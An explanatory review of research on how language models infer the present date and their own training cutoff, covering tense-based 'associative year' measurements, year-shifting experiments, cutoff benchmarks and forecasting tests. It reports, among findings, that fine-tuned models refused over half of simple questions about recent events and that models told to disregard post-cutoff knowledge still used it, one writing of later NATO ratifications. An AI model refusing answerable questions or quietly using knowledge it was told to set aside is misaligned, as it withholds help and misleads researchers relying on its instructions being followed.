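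The model did well on each series taken alone. It usually dated a figure's release roughly correctly, and its errors clustered within a few days of the release. Crane and colleagues called a day problematic for a series if more than half of the ten answers cited a figure that had not yet been published. This happened on just under 7% of days for consumer prices and less often for every other series. But the problematic days differed between series, so 20.2% of days were problematic for at least one of the 13.

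The model more often cited an old figure when a newer one was available than cited a figure that had not yet been published. Its responses sometimes described this as being conservative. A model that recalls release dates imprecisely can reduce one of these errors only by making more of the other. When Crane and colleagues told the model to count a figure as published if it was at least 51% sure, it became more accurate on construction spending but less accurate on consumer prices, where it now cited unpublished figures too often.

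In early January 2015, the model confidently cited the US employment report for December before it came out on January 9. The monthly report is normally released on the first Friday of the following month, which would have been January 2. The model seems to have filled the gap by applying the normal schedule, much as a person would.

A model could also use this knowledge in reverse to date a text very precisely. For example, a reader who knows the release calendar can identify the exact day of a message that complains about "this morning's inflation figure for November". Crane and colleagues didn't test this, because their prompt stated the day. They measured knowledge that a model would need for this kind of dating, and found it accurate to within a few days for a period about ten years before the model's cutoff.

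That knowledge is weaker for recent dates. Crane and colleagues also asked the same model for the values of four indicators in every quarter since the 1940s. For most of the indicators, the typical error roughly doubled over the year leading up to the model's cutoff in April 2024. The number of quarters is small, but a likely reason for the increase is that a model's training data contains the least text about the months just before its cutoff. News reports mention a statistic as soon as it is released, while books and academic papers that discuss it appear months or years later.

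Models can also mix information from different dates in their training data. Statisticians revise their estimates of economic growth for years after first publishing them. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised value, the answers resembled a mixture of the revised and first published values. The researchers suggest that a model often can't infer when a passage in its training data was written, because many passages carry no clear date.

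### Time in a model's internal numbers

A model may contain information about dates that doesn't appear in its answers. As it processes a text, it computes lists of numbers called activations, one list for each word or piece of a word at each layer of the network. Researchers can train a small, separate program called a probe to predict a property, such as the year of an event, from these activations. If the probe succeeds on examples it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about that property, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information when it answers.

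Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, cite an earlier study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used probes to find such information in Meta's Llama 2 models. Their own method trains no probe and needs no access to activations. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models return to represent an entire text, and that search engines use to find similar texts:

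1. Choose a few pairs of seed texts, each with one early and one late text.
2. Subtract the embedding of one text in each pair from that of the other, in the same order every time, and add up the differences. The result is a direction that runs between early and late.
3. Score every other text by how closely its embedding points in that direction.

The scores put texts in order but don't assign them years. Feuerstein and colleagues measured the quality of the order with Kendall's τ:

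τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect order scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. On State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, with three pairs of seeds, a model from the company Voyage AI scored 0.79 and OpenAI's older ada-002 scored 0.59. This means they put about 90% and 80% of the pairs of addresses in the right order.

The method also worked on newspaper reports from May 2020 to October 2025, when Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the articles from each day. It worked better over long periods than over short ones, where daily news obscured the slower trend.

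Presidential speeches are full of explicit dates and current events, so these results don't isolate implicit cues. When Feuerstein and colleagues masked years, events and personal names, the order still emerged, though they call this result preliminary. They also found that a direction calculated from one period did not reliably order earlier or later texts. They conclude that the direction reflects how topics drifted during that period and is not a general axis of time. If so, a similar signal inside a chat model would be of limited help in dating texts written after its training cutoff.

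### Truesight

Some people who work closely with language models believe that the models can infer a great deal about a writer from very little text, an ability they call truesight. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that reads one paragraph and concludes that its author is a non-native English speaker, probably from Northern Europe, who works in finance and typed it on a phone.

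There is a reasonable argument for expecting language models to infer when a text was written. A model learns to predict the next word. An economist and a high-school student continue the same sentence differently, so a model that can tell them apart predicts better. The same applies to dates, since people in 1990 and 2020 also continue sentences differently. But the incentive to learn dates is probably weaker, because the year makes no difference to most words in most sentences.

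The anecdotes are poor evidence. People share the guesses that astonished them and forget the ones that missed, so nobody knows the success rate. A guess can also sound more specific than it is if it fits most people who paste text into a chatbot. *Truesight* acknowledges that such stories show correct guesses are possible but don't establish a capability, and it lists several ordinary explanations for a correct guess: the text may state the fact outright, a company or place name may give it away, or the model may have been trained on the author's writing.

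The post proposes a benchmark to rule these out, but its author had not built it. The benchmark would mask names, paraphrase the texts to remove their style, and compare well-known authors with private ones whose writing the model cannot have seen. It would also make the model choose from fixed options, because an assistant may have learned that guessing at personal details is rude. None of the proposed tasks involves dating a text, but the same controls would suit a dating test well.

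### Cue by cue

Of the four kinds of cue in the stamp message, officeholders come closest to having been tested separately. Herel and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters switched between Trump and Biden as the likelier president in step with their terms. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a small Mistral model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992 but wrongly gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. These are single illustrations, and the first concerns an unusually well-known office. TimeStress includes heads of government, but its reported averages pool them with spouses, sports teams and more than 80 other kinds of relation.

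The nearest evidence on prices is Crane and colleagues' test of economic statistics, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled annual inflation in the 2010s with a typical error of only 0.15 percentage points. But inflation measures how fast prices in general are rising, and the same rate recurs in many years, so knowing it isn't enough to work out when a stamp cost 49 cents.

None of these experiments tests technologies separately. Herel and colleagues have a category for science and technology, but Hinton's resignation is a dated event, whereas a mention of an iPhone only rules out the years before 2007. A separate test would be needed to show whether a general model treats a gadget as evidence of the earliest possible date or as typical of the years in which people wrote about it most.

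Phrasing is the most indirect evidence of a text's date. Models trained to date texts can use it, and the general models that Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested could usually recognize it, but nobody asked those models to name a year. Fittschen and colleagues' small models, each trained from scratch on one period between 1750 and 1940, predicted text from their own period best and text from more distant periods progressively worse. An unmodified Llama 3 showed only slight preferences among the periods, as expected of a model trained on all of them.

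Feuerstein and colleagues' masking test comes closest to isolating phrasing in a general-purpose model, but masking names and years leaves the topic as a clue. Kosch and colleagues removed the topic by keeping only function words. One could test a chat model the same way by blanking out a text's content words and asking for the year.

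## The year a model assumes when nothing states it

When a message contains no clue to the date, a model has only its starting assumption about the present. This assumption is the prior, P(t), in Bayes' rule, so it also affects what the model should conclude from any clues a message does contain. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the assumed year both by observing which verb tense a model chooses and by asking the model what year it is. In the finished OLMo 2 assistants, the two results agree to within about a year, although they come from different phases of training.

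### Reading the year from verb tense

Writers reveal roughly when they are writing by the tense they choose. "In 1960 there were" comes from somebody writing after 1960, and "In 2060 there will be" from somebody writing before 2060. A model that has learned this pattern must switch from one tense to the other at some year, and the year of the switch is its associative current year. The procedure for finding it has three steps:

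1. Give the model the opening "In [year] there" for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050.
2. For each year *y*, add the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next word to get p(past), and those of "is", "are" and "will" to get p(future).
3. Take the first year for which p(past) < p(future).

Present and future tense count together because English doesn't separate them cleanly. "In 2027 there is" could describe the present, or it could begin a sentence about the future, such as "In 2027 there is an election scheduled". On average, the five verb forms received over 90% of the next-word probability in each of the 13 base models tested, so ignoring other words loses little.

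Suppose a model gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| Year in the prompt | was | were | is | are | will | p(past) | p(future) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2022 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 2024 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

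The associative current year is 2023, the first year for which the model gives "is" a higher probability than "was". The probabilities change gradually from year to year, so moving three points of probability from "is" to "was" in the 2023 row would change the answer to 2024.

The method needs a sentence in which nothing else shifts the point of view. For example, "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there" calls for "were" whenever it is written. Otherwise, the wording matters little. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and used a dictionary of verbs to sort the wider range of continuations by tense. They also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and the same sentence with "is". The shift from past to present appeared in both sets. In the second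 set, both versions of the sentence also became much less probable for years after the training cutoff, presumably because few training texts mention those years.

### How close the reading comes to the training cutoff

A second version of the prompt, "In [year] [month] there", gives a month as well as a year. These are the readings for all 13 base models:

| Base model | Training cutoff | Associative year | Associative year and month |
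|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
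| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The associative year missed the declared cutoff by 0.85 years on average, and the version with months missed it by 0.75 years. Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia method missed by 2.71 years on the same models, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because that method estimates the effective cutoff.

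More than half of the total error in the month version comes from one model, OLMo 2 7B. Its estimate, January 2029, is 61 months late, although its estimate for the year alone is only a year late. The other 12 models average under five months of error. A rule based on a crossing point is vulnerable to errors like this because, when the two probabilities stay close for several years, a small change in either can move the crossing a long way.

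The 13 cutoffs all fall in either 2020 or 2023, so answering "2023" for every model would give an average error of 1.15 years, not much worse than the 0.85 years achieved. Better evidence comes from the readings, which separate the two groups completely. The five models with data up to 2020 gave 2019 or 2020, and the eight with data into 2023 gave years from 2021 to 2024, so a model's choice of tense clearly depends on where its data end.

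The readings also tend to be too early. Four match the year of the cutoff, eight are before it and one is after it, so the average reading is about eight months early. The composition of the training texts would explain this. For example, if a model's data end in December 2023, people who wrote about 2022 before that year used the future tense, those who wrote during it used the present, and only those who wrote in 2023 had much reason to use the past. If the first two groups together wrote more of the sentences about 2022 than the third, the model will switch tense at 2022, a year before its data end.

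OLMo 2's training data is public, so Van Adrichem and colleagues could check it directly. They sampled each of the two pre-training stages, counted how often each verb form followed the exact words "In [year] there", and applied the same rule to the counts. They then repeated this with a looser match, counting years and verbs that appeared in the same sentence.

| Source of the reading | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
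|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of exact phrases | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count within sentences | 2017 | 2023 |

All four readings shifted to later years when the training data changed. Between those changes they stayed fairly steady, and post-training barely affected them. The associative year therefore seems to reflect how people write about each year in the training texts. Nothing in training requires the model to infer when it will be used.

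### The year a model gives when asked

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the declarative current year with ten direct prompts for the present year. Base models completed sentences such as "Today, the year is", and assistants answered questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" The declarative current year is the average of the model's most probable answers to these prompts, rounded to a whole year.

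The year OLMo 2's base models assumed varied across prompts. After the second stage of pre-training, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger model's averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. The models assigned a probability of only about 6% to their chosen years. This is reasonable for a program that continues documents, because "Today, the year is" could open a short story set in 1987 or a blog post from 2011, and there is no particular reason for a base model to predict the year its data end.

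Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, changed this abruptly. Developers train the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Afterwards, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, with average probabilities of 60% and 52.5%. Later steps barely changed the answer. Because 2023 is both the models' cutoff year and the most common year in the fine-tuning examples, the result alone doesn't show which of the two matters, or whether practice at answering questions would have been enough to cause the change.

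Two further experiments separated these explanations. In the first, van Adrichem and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples and no years. The resulting model gave 2021 for all nine prompts that produced a year. So practice at following instructions is enough to make the answers consistent, even when the examples contain no dates. But a control model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 2023, and it gave its answer a probability of 47.5%, compared with 19% for the model trained without years.

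In the second experiment, they kept all the examples but added a fixed amount to every four-digit number. They trained eight models this way, with shifts between −35 and +200 years. The declarative year followed the shift to within one year in all eight models. A model trained on examples moved forward by 200 years gave the year as 2223.

These experiments give developers a fairly direct way to choose the year an assistant names. But if a company reuses old fine-tuning examples for a model with newer pre-training data, the model may well wrongly name the year of the examples.

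### How the model produces each year

The model could still use one stored value for the year both when it picks a tense and when it answers a question. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for such a value by altering the activations of OLMo 2 7B.

For the associative year, they gave the model two prompts with different years, such as "In 1950, there" and "In 2950, there". They searched the activations for a single direction that carried the information the model needed to choose the tense. They tested each candidate by copying the value along that direction from the second prompt into the first and checking whether "was" became "will". They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22.

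In the controls, copying values along a random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, which is the share where both prompts called for the same tense anyway. Values copied from phrases like "In Amsterdam, there" mostly failed to change the tense. But values copied from numbers like 1953 in a sum gave the expected tense over 90% of the time in five early layers. The early layers evidently encode only that a number looks like a certain year, and later layers add the context.

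The researchers compare this with the way language models retrieve facts. Just as a model can retrieve "Paris" when it reads "France", it can retrieve "past" when it reads "1950". Such a system needs no separate entry for the present year, because the present is only the point where the entries change from "past" to "future" between one year and the next.

To study the declarative year, researchers blocked parts of the model's computation, one piece of text and five layers at a time, and measured how much its preferred answer weakened. They used four groups of prompts, built around "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered most were fairly consistent within a group but differed between groups. Blocking the computation at the first word of the prompt often weakened the answer most, even when that word had nothing to do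 with time. Networks of this type tend to direct a lot of attention to the first word whatever it is, so this effect may have little to do with dates.

This is good evidence that the answer to a direct question doesn't depend on the same steps as the choice of tense. It is weaker evidence that the declarative year has no common mechanism, because the search covered only four groups of prompts on one model, and another technique might find one.

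### Events that name no year

All the tests described so far put a year in the prompt or ask for one. Testing whether a model can infer the present from context requires prompts that do neither. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran two such experiments on the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The first test used 29 phrases that identify an event between 2010 and 2028 without giving its date, such as "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there" (2013) and "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" (2026). A model that recalled the date of each event and compared it with its own present should have switched to "is" or "will" for events near or after its cutoff in 2023. No model did. The past tense dominated even for future events, and fine-tuning strengthened this preference.

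Some of the phrases were poor tests. The phrase "During the US presidential election campaign won by Trump, there" is listed for both 2016 and 2024, and "won" already implies that the campaign is over. The models also could not date DeepSeek's 2025 model release, because their data ended before it. The phrases about the Olympic Games and the World Cup were fairer tests, since organizers announce the hosts years in advance, and the models still favored the past tense for them.

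The phrasing may be part of the reason. Most sentences that begin with "During the" and a specific event are about the past, so a model can choose the past tense without retrieving the event's date. The results therefore show that these models didn't use an event's date to choose the tense, but not whether they knew the date.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked models for the latest instance of something that recurs. The questions covered 18 facts, including the host of the most recent Winter Olympics, the winners of several Nobel Prizes, the Chinese zodiac animal and the heads of several governments. Each answer implies a range of years. If a model names PyeongChang as the Olympics host, for example, its answer implies that the present is between 2018 and 2021. The researchers worded each question three ways, for 54 prompts per model, and graded every answer by hand.

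| Response | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as of 2023 | 4% | 25% |
| Real but older answer | 81% | 16% |
| Invented or invalid answer | 15% | 5% |
| Refusal | 0% | 54% |

(The 16% is what remains after the other three figures for the fine-tuned models.)

The base models fail even though their associative years are 2023 and 2024. The same model can switch tense at the right year and still name an Olympic host from years earlier, probably because its training texts contain the answers of every period. In an article from 2010, "the most recent Winter Olympics" means Vancouver, and by 2023 such articles had accumulated for decades. A base model that continues the sentence as a typical document would is likely to give an old answer.

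Fine-tuning made the answers more current but also led to many refusals. A refusal doesn't show which year a model assumes, so the 25% may understate how well these models could do if they had to answer.

These two experiments are the closest in the paper to inferring the present from a message, and both used models of at most 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. GPT-4 could date most of Wallat and colleagues' events to the right year, so a larger model might at least have the knowledge that the first experiment requires. It could also write down the event's date and compare it with the present before answering, which neither experiment gave the models the opportunity to do.

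### Attempts to move the year

A developer who wants a model to assume a different year can state that year in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the sentence "The current year is [target year]" for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They first fine-tuned a version of OLMo 2 1B with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023, so that it would learn to use such a statement.

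This model named the target year in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of 0.45 years. Its associative year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases (6 of 351) and stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt stated. A constant associative year would have matched once. A control model whose fine-tuning included no dated system prompts named the target year in 50.7% of cases, and its associative year matched in 1.4%. Stating a date therefore helps a model name the year much more when its fine-tuning included dated prompts.

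They then tried the same system prompt on OLMo 2 7B and on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families:

| Model | Declarative year matches target | Associative year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
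| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues correctly conclude that prompting can't reliably shift the associative year, but the table shows that it sometimes can. Qwen's largest model matched the target exactly for 187 of the 351 years, many of them necessarily decades away from its training. The scores don't rise steadily with size. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model followed the stated year almost perfectly when asked, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so less than a third of the time. The larger model probably understood the sentence, so the difference may lie in how each model responds to the ten questions, for example by declining to name a year.

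Two other approaches change the model itself. One is the year-shifted fine-tuning described above. The other is weight editing, which alters selected parameters to replace a stored association without retraining the whole network. The researchers used one editing method to rewrite the single fact "The current year is", and another to rewrite many links between years and tenses. For eight target years, the associative year of OLMo 2 1B came out as follows:

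| Target year | Dated system prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Editing the links between years and tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Editing the links worked well, with a largest error of six years, but the edited models still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. Editing the single fact made the model name every target year correctly, but its associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. No single method moved both years to the target across the whole range. The researchers don't report combining the methods, though edited tenses with a dated system prompt would be an obvious combination to try.

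Van Adrichem and colleagues describe fine-tuning as succeeding only for targets close to the starting point, but direction seems to matter too. A shift of 35 years forward moved the associative year to 2050, while a shift of only 15 years back left it at 2020. The pre-training data may explain the difference. It includes a huge number of sentences that pair "in 2010" with "was", and fine-tuning has to overcome them all to move the present back to 2008. Sentences about 2040 are rare, so a forward shift has much less to overcome.

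The crossing year can also look right when most of the tenses are wrong. To catch this, the researchers calculated an associative cross-entropy, which scores the tense for every year from 1900 to 2250:

ACE = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct tense in year y)

Here N is the number of years. The correct tense is the past for years before the target and the present or future from the target onward. The two probabilities are first rescaled to add up to one. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives each tense 50% for every year scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The models fine-tuned toward 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, much worse than an even split, although their crossing years were only one and eight years off. Even the system prompt that moved the crossing to exactly 2029 produced a score of 0.91. Editing the links never produced a score above 0.10.

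In ordinary use, an assistant needs to shift only a year or two past its cutoff, not to 1988 or 2223. The nearest target in the table, 2029, is the one that every method reached. A system prompt may therefore work better in practice than 1.7% suggests, at least for the crossing year. But a system prompt states the date, and none of these experiments tested whether implicit evidence, such as an unfamiliar price or a new officeholder, would shift either year.

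### From the cutoff to the present

A model's training cutoff, even if known exactly, is a poor estimate of the present date. Every customer conversation takes place after the cutoff, so the estimate is always too early and the errors never cancel out.

A simple calculation gives a better guess. Write *C* for the cutoff, *R* for the release date and *E* for the date when the model leaves service. If people use the model equally on every day between *R* and *E*, the average distance from the cutoff to the present is:

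average gap = (R − C) + (E − R) / 2

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of December 1, 2025, according to its model page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. OpenAI released the model on April 23, 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). ChatGPT is due to drop it on October 14, 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*.

The delay before release was 143 days, and the model will be in ChatGPT for 174 days. The average gap is therefore 143 + 174/2 = 230 days, or about seven and a half months. This puts the middle of the model's use at July 19, 2026.

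| Guess at the present | Smallest error | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff (December 1, 2025) | 143 days | 230 days | 317 days |
| Release (April 23, 2026) | 0 days | 87 days | 174 days |
| Middle of use (July 19, 2026) | 0 days | about 44 days | 87 days |

Guessing the middle of the period cuts the average error to less than a fifth of the error from guessing the cutoff date. The difference is just as large if the model only has to name the year. GPT-5.5 is in ChatGPT only during 2026, so it would be wrong every day if it answered with the year of its cutoff. But this depends on the calendar, since the same rule would give Claude Fable 5.1, whose cutoff is in June, the right year until the end of December.

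The assumption of equal use every day is crude, because use may rise after release as customers switch over, or fall once a newer model appears. The end date also varies with the product. Business Today reports that developers can keep using GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models. If they used it for a full year after release, the average gap would grow to almost eleven months.

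A more basic problem for the model is that neither *R* nor *E* has happened when pre-training ends. It would have to estimate them from the history of earlier models or learn them from the developer in post-training. That history gives a usable but rough estimate, because the delay before release was nearly five months for GPT-5.5, more than twice as long as for Fable 5.1. Developers could instead move the years in the fine-tuning examples forward, since both years that van Adrichem and colleagues measured closely followed a six-year shift. They would have to choose which years to move, because adding six to every four-digit number would also teach the model that the first moon landing took place in 1975.

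Even a model's estimate of *C* may be unreliable. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.5 gave its own cutoff as June 2024 in one product and August 2025 in another. This is one person's anecdote, but it illustrates the risk. Adding seven and a half months to June 2024 gives a date in early 2025, more than a year before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model.

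A good starting estimate also changes which clues are useful. A mention of a 78-cent stamp gives GPT-5.5 no information about the present date, because the model can use only the date that price began, which was months before its release. An 82-cent stamp would help only if the model identified the price as newer than its training data.

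## How sharply models separate text from before and after their training

The boundary between text from a model's training period and newer text can be sharp in two senses. First, the model's knowledge may stop abruptly rather than fade out, which researchers can measure by asking about dated events. Second, the model may be able to identify a particular text as written after its training. Even a model whose knowledge stops on a single day could be unable to identify that date.

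### Where a model's knowledge stops

*LLMLagBench*, which a team at the University of Lodz in Poland built in 2025, asks models about news events in date order and looks for the point where the answers get worse. It works like this:

1. The team collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. About ten outlets on average had reported each story they selected.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted some 8,400 questions from the articles.
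3. People checked the drafts and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They rejected questions that somebody could have answered before the event, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.
4. Each tested model answers every question. The prompt asks it to write "I don't know" instead of speculating.
5. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with the correct one and gives it a faithfulness score of 0 (no overlap), 1 (partial overlap) or 2 (full agreement).
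6. An algorithm called PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, searches the sequence of scores for changepoints.

The automatic grading seems sound. On 500 questions, DeepSeek's scores agreed with those of two human graders at Cohen's kappas of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

PELT cuts the sequence into segments in whichever way has the lowest total cost:

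total cost = Σ cost(segment) + β × (number of changepoints)

For shifts in an average, a common choice of segment cost is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the segment's mean. The constant β is a penalty for each changepoint. Without it, the cheapest solution would put a cut wherever the score changed at all. Suppose eight questions in date order receive the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, and β is 2:

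| Division | Squared distances | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changepoint | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One, after the fourth question | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Two, in the best places | 1.25 | 4 | 5.25 |

PELT would report one changepoint, after the fourth question. A much smaller β would produce more changepoints, so whether a model seems to have one boundary or several depends partly on β.

Three of the 35 models tested show how different the boundaries can be:

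| Model | Changepoints | Average score by segment | Refusals by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 18, 2024; January 1, 2025 | 1.67 before the first | 6.5% before, 77.0% after |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | February 19, 2023; December 16, 2024 | 1.25, then 0.93, then 0.05 | 28.7%, then 46.8%, then 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | September 3, 2023 | 0.72, then 0.19 | 5.9%, then 32.2% |

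Grok-4 comes closest to a sharp boundary between text from before and after its training. Its two changepoints are 44 days apart, with only about 44 questions between them, and fall around xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024.

Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge becomes sparse well before it ends. The model begins refusing nearly half of the questions about events after February 2023, although its last changepoint is close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. A cutoff date based on where the model stops being dependable would therefore be 22 months earlier than one based on where it stops having any knowledge.

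GPT-OSS-120B has a single changepoint, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024. Its score also had less room to fall, since it averaged only 0.72 out of 2 in its better period. Model size also affects the result. Google declares an August 2024 cutoff for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the last changepoint is in May 2024 for the 27-billion-parameter model and in January 2024 for the 4-billion-parameter model. A small model probably needs more repetitions of a fact in training to recall it, and the newest facts appear least often.

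The Lodz team suggests that when a model has several changepoints, they may correspond to phases of its training. The full results cast some doubt on this, because at least thirteen models from nine companies have a changepoint between February 12 and 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have each finished a phase of training in the same two weeks.

A shared cause is more likely. The questions may have become harder around then, although Grok-4's scores don't drop at that date. Or the companies may have relied on the same public collections of web pages. RefinedWeb, one of the collections Cheng and colleagues examined, also ends in February 2023. The date of a changepoint can therefore reflect the questions or the available data as much as how a developer trained a particular model.

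### Old copies and the blurred edge

Cheng and colleagues measured effective cutoffs without asking any questions. They used perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | all words before it) )

N is the number of words or word pieces in the text. If a model gives each one a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among twenty equally likely options each time. Text that resembles the training data has a lower perplexity.

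They took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the perplexity of the beginning of each version, averaged the results by month after dropping the most extreme 5%, and rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Rescaling makes different models comparable but hides how deep each dip is, because shallow and deep dips both end up spanning 0 to 1.

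Models trained only on the Pile, a public collection from 2020, had a distinct dip in March 2020. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month, which its makers deliberately repeated three times. When developers trained another version of Pythia, one of these models, on the Pile with duplicates removed, the distinct dip disappeared and the minimum moved earlier, because removing duplicates took out the extra March 2020 copies but left older ones from the rest of the web.

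RefinedWeb excluded Wikipedia's site to keep out all Wikipedia text, but copies on other sites got through. A Falcon model trained on this collection matched Wikipedia about equally well for every month from late 2019 to early 2021.

The boundary is sharper in news articles, because each is published at a particular time and seldom changes much afterwards. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on *New York Times* articles, and the perplexity of three Pile-trained models began to rise in early 2020, when their web data ended. The articles stop in July 2020, so the test covers only a few months beyond the boundary.

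Stamp prices probably resemble Wikipedia pages more than news. Even if a model's training data includes the 82-cent price, many more pages in it will give 78 cents or an older rate, so the model could treat 82 cents as unfamiliar. Older text probably biases the associative current year, another outside estimate of the cutoff, in the same way.

### A jump in forecasting errors

Forecasting gives a way to measure the boundary without asking a model to recall a fact. A model that has read about the outcome of an event can "predict" it well, and the advantage should vanish at the cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They scored the answers with the Brier score:

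B = (p − y)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The models averaged 0.11 on questions settled before the earliest of their cutoffs and 0.24 on questions settled after the latest one, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. Human forecasters averaged 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two groups in the first two weeks after each question opened, so the later questions were about as hard as the earlier ones for people who had to predict both.

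The rise also happens at a different time for each of the two models whose results Li and colleagues plotted by quarter. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 in January 2025. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, which only DeepSeek's training data cover, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that came after both cutoffs, with 0.23 against 0.21, so its better score in that quarter isn't simply due to better forecasting.

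This is good evidence of a real boundary, but quarterly averages can't show whether knowledge stops within a week or declines over three months. DeepSeek's cutoff is also uncertain. Li and colleagues give it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and the 2026 study *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* notes that the company has never stated one.

### Instructions to disregard later knowledge

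Li and colleagues found these jumps even though the prompts told the models to use only what they could have known before January 1, 2023. If such instructions worked, researchers could test forecasting methods on past events instead of waiting for new ones. The experiment tests whether a model can sort its knowledge by time. If it could, it would ignore everything after the given date and do equally well on both groups of questions.

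The instruction closed only 48% of the gap overall, including 91% for business questions and 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference, although over 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the given date. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and wrote that Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments had ratified the membership.

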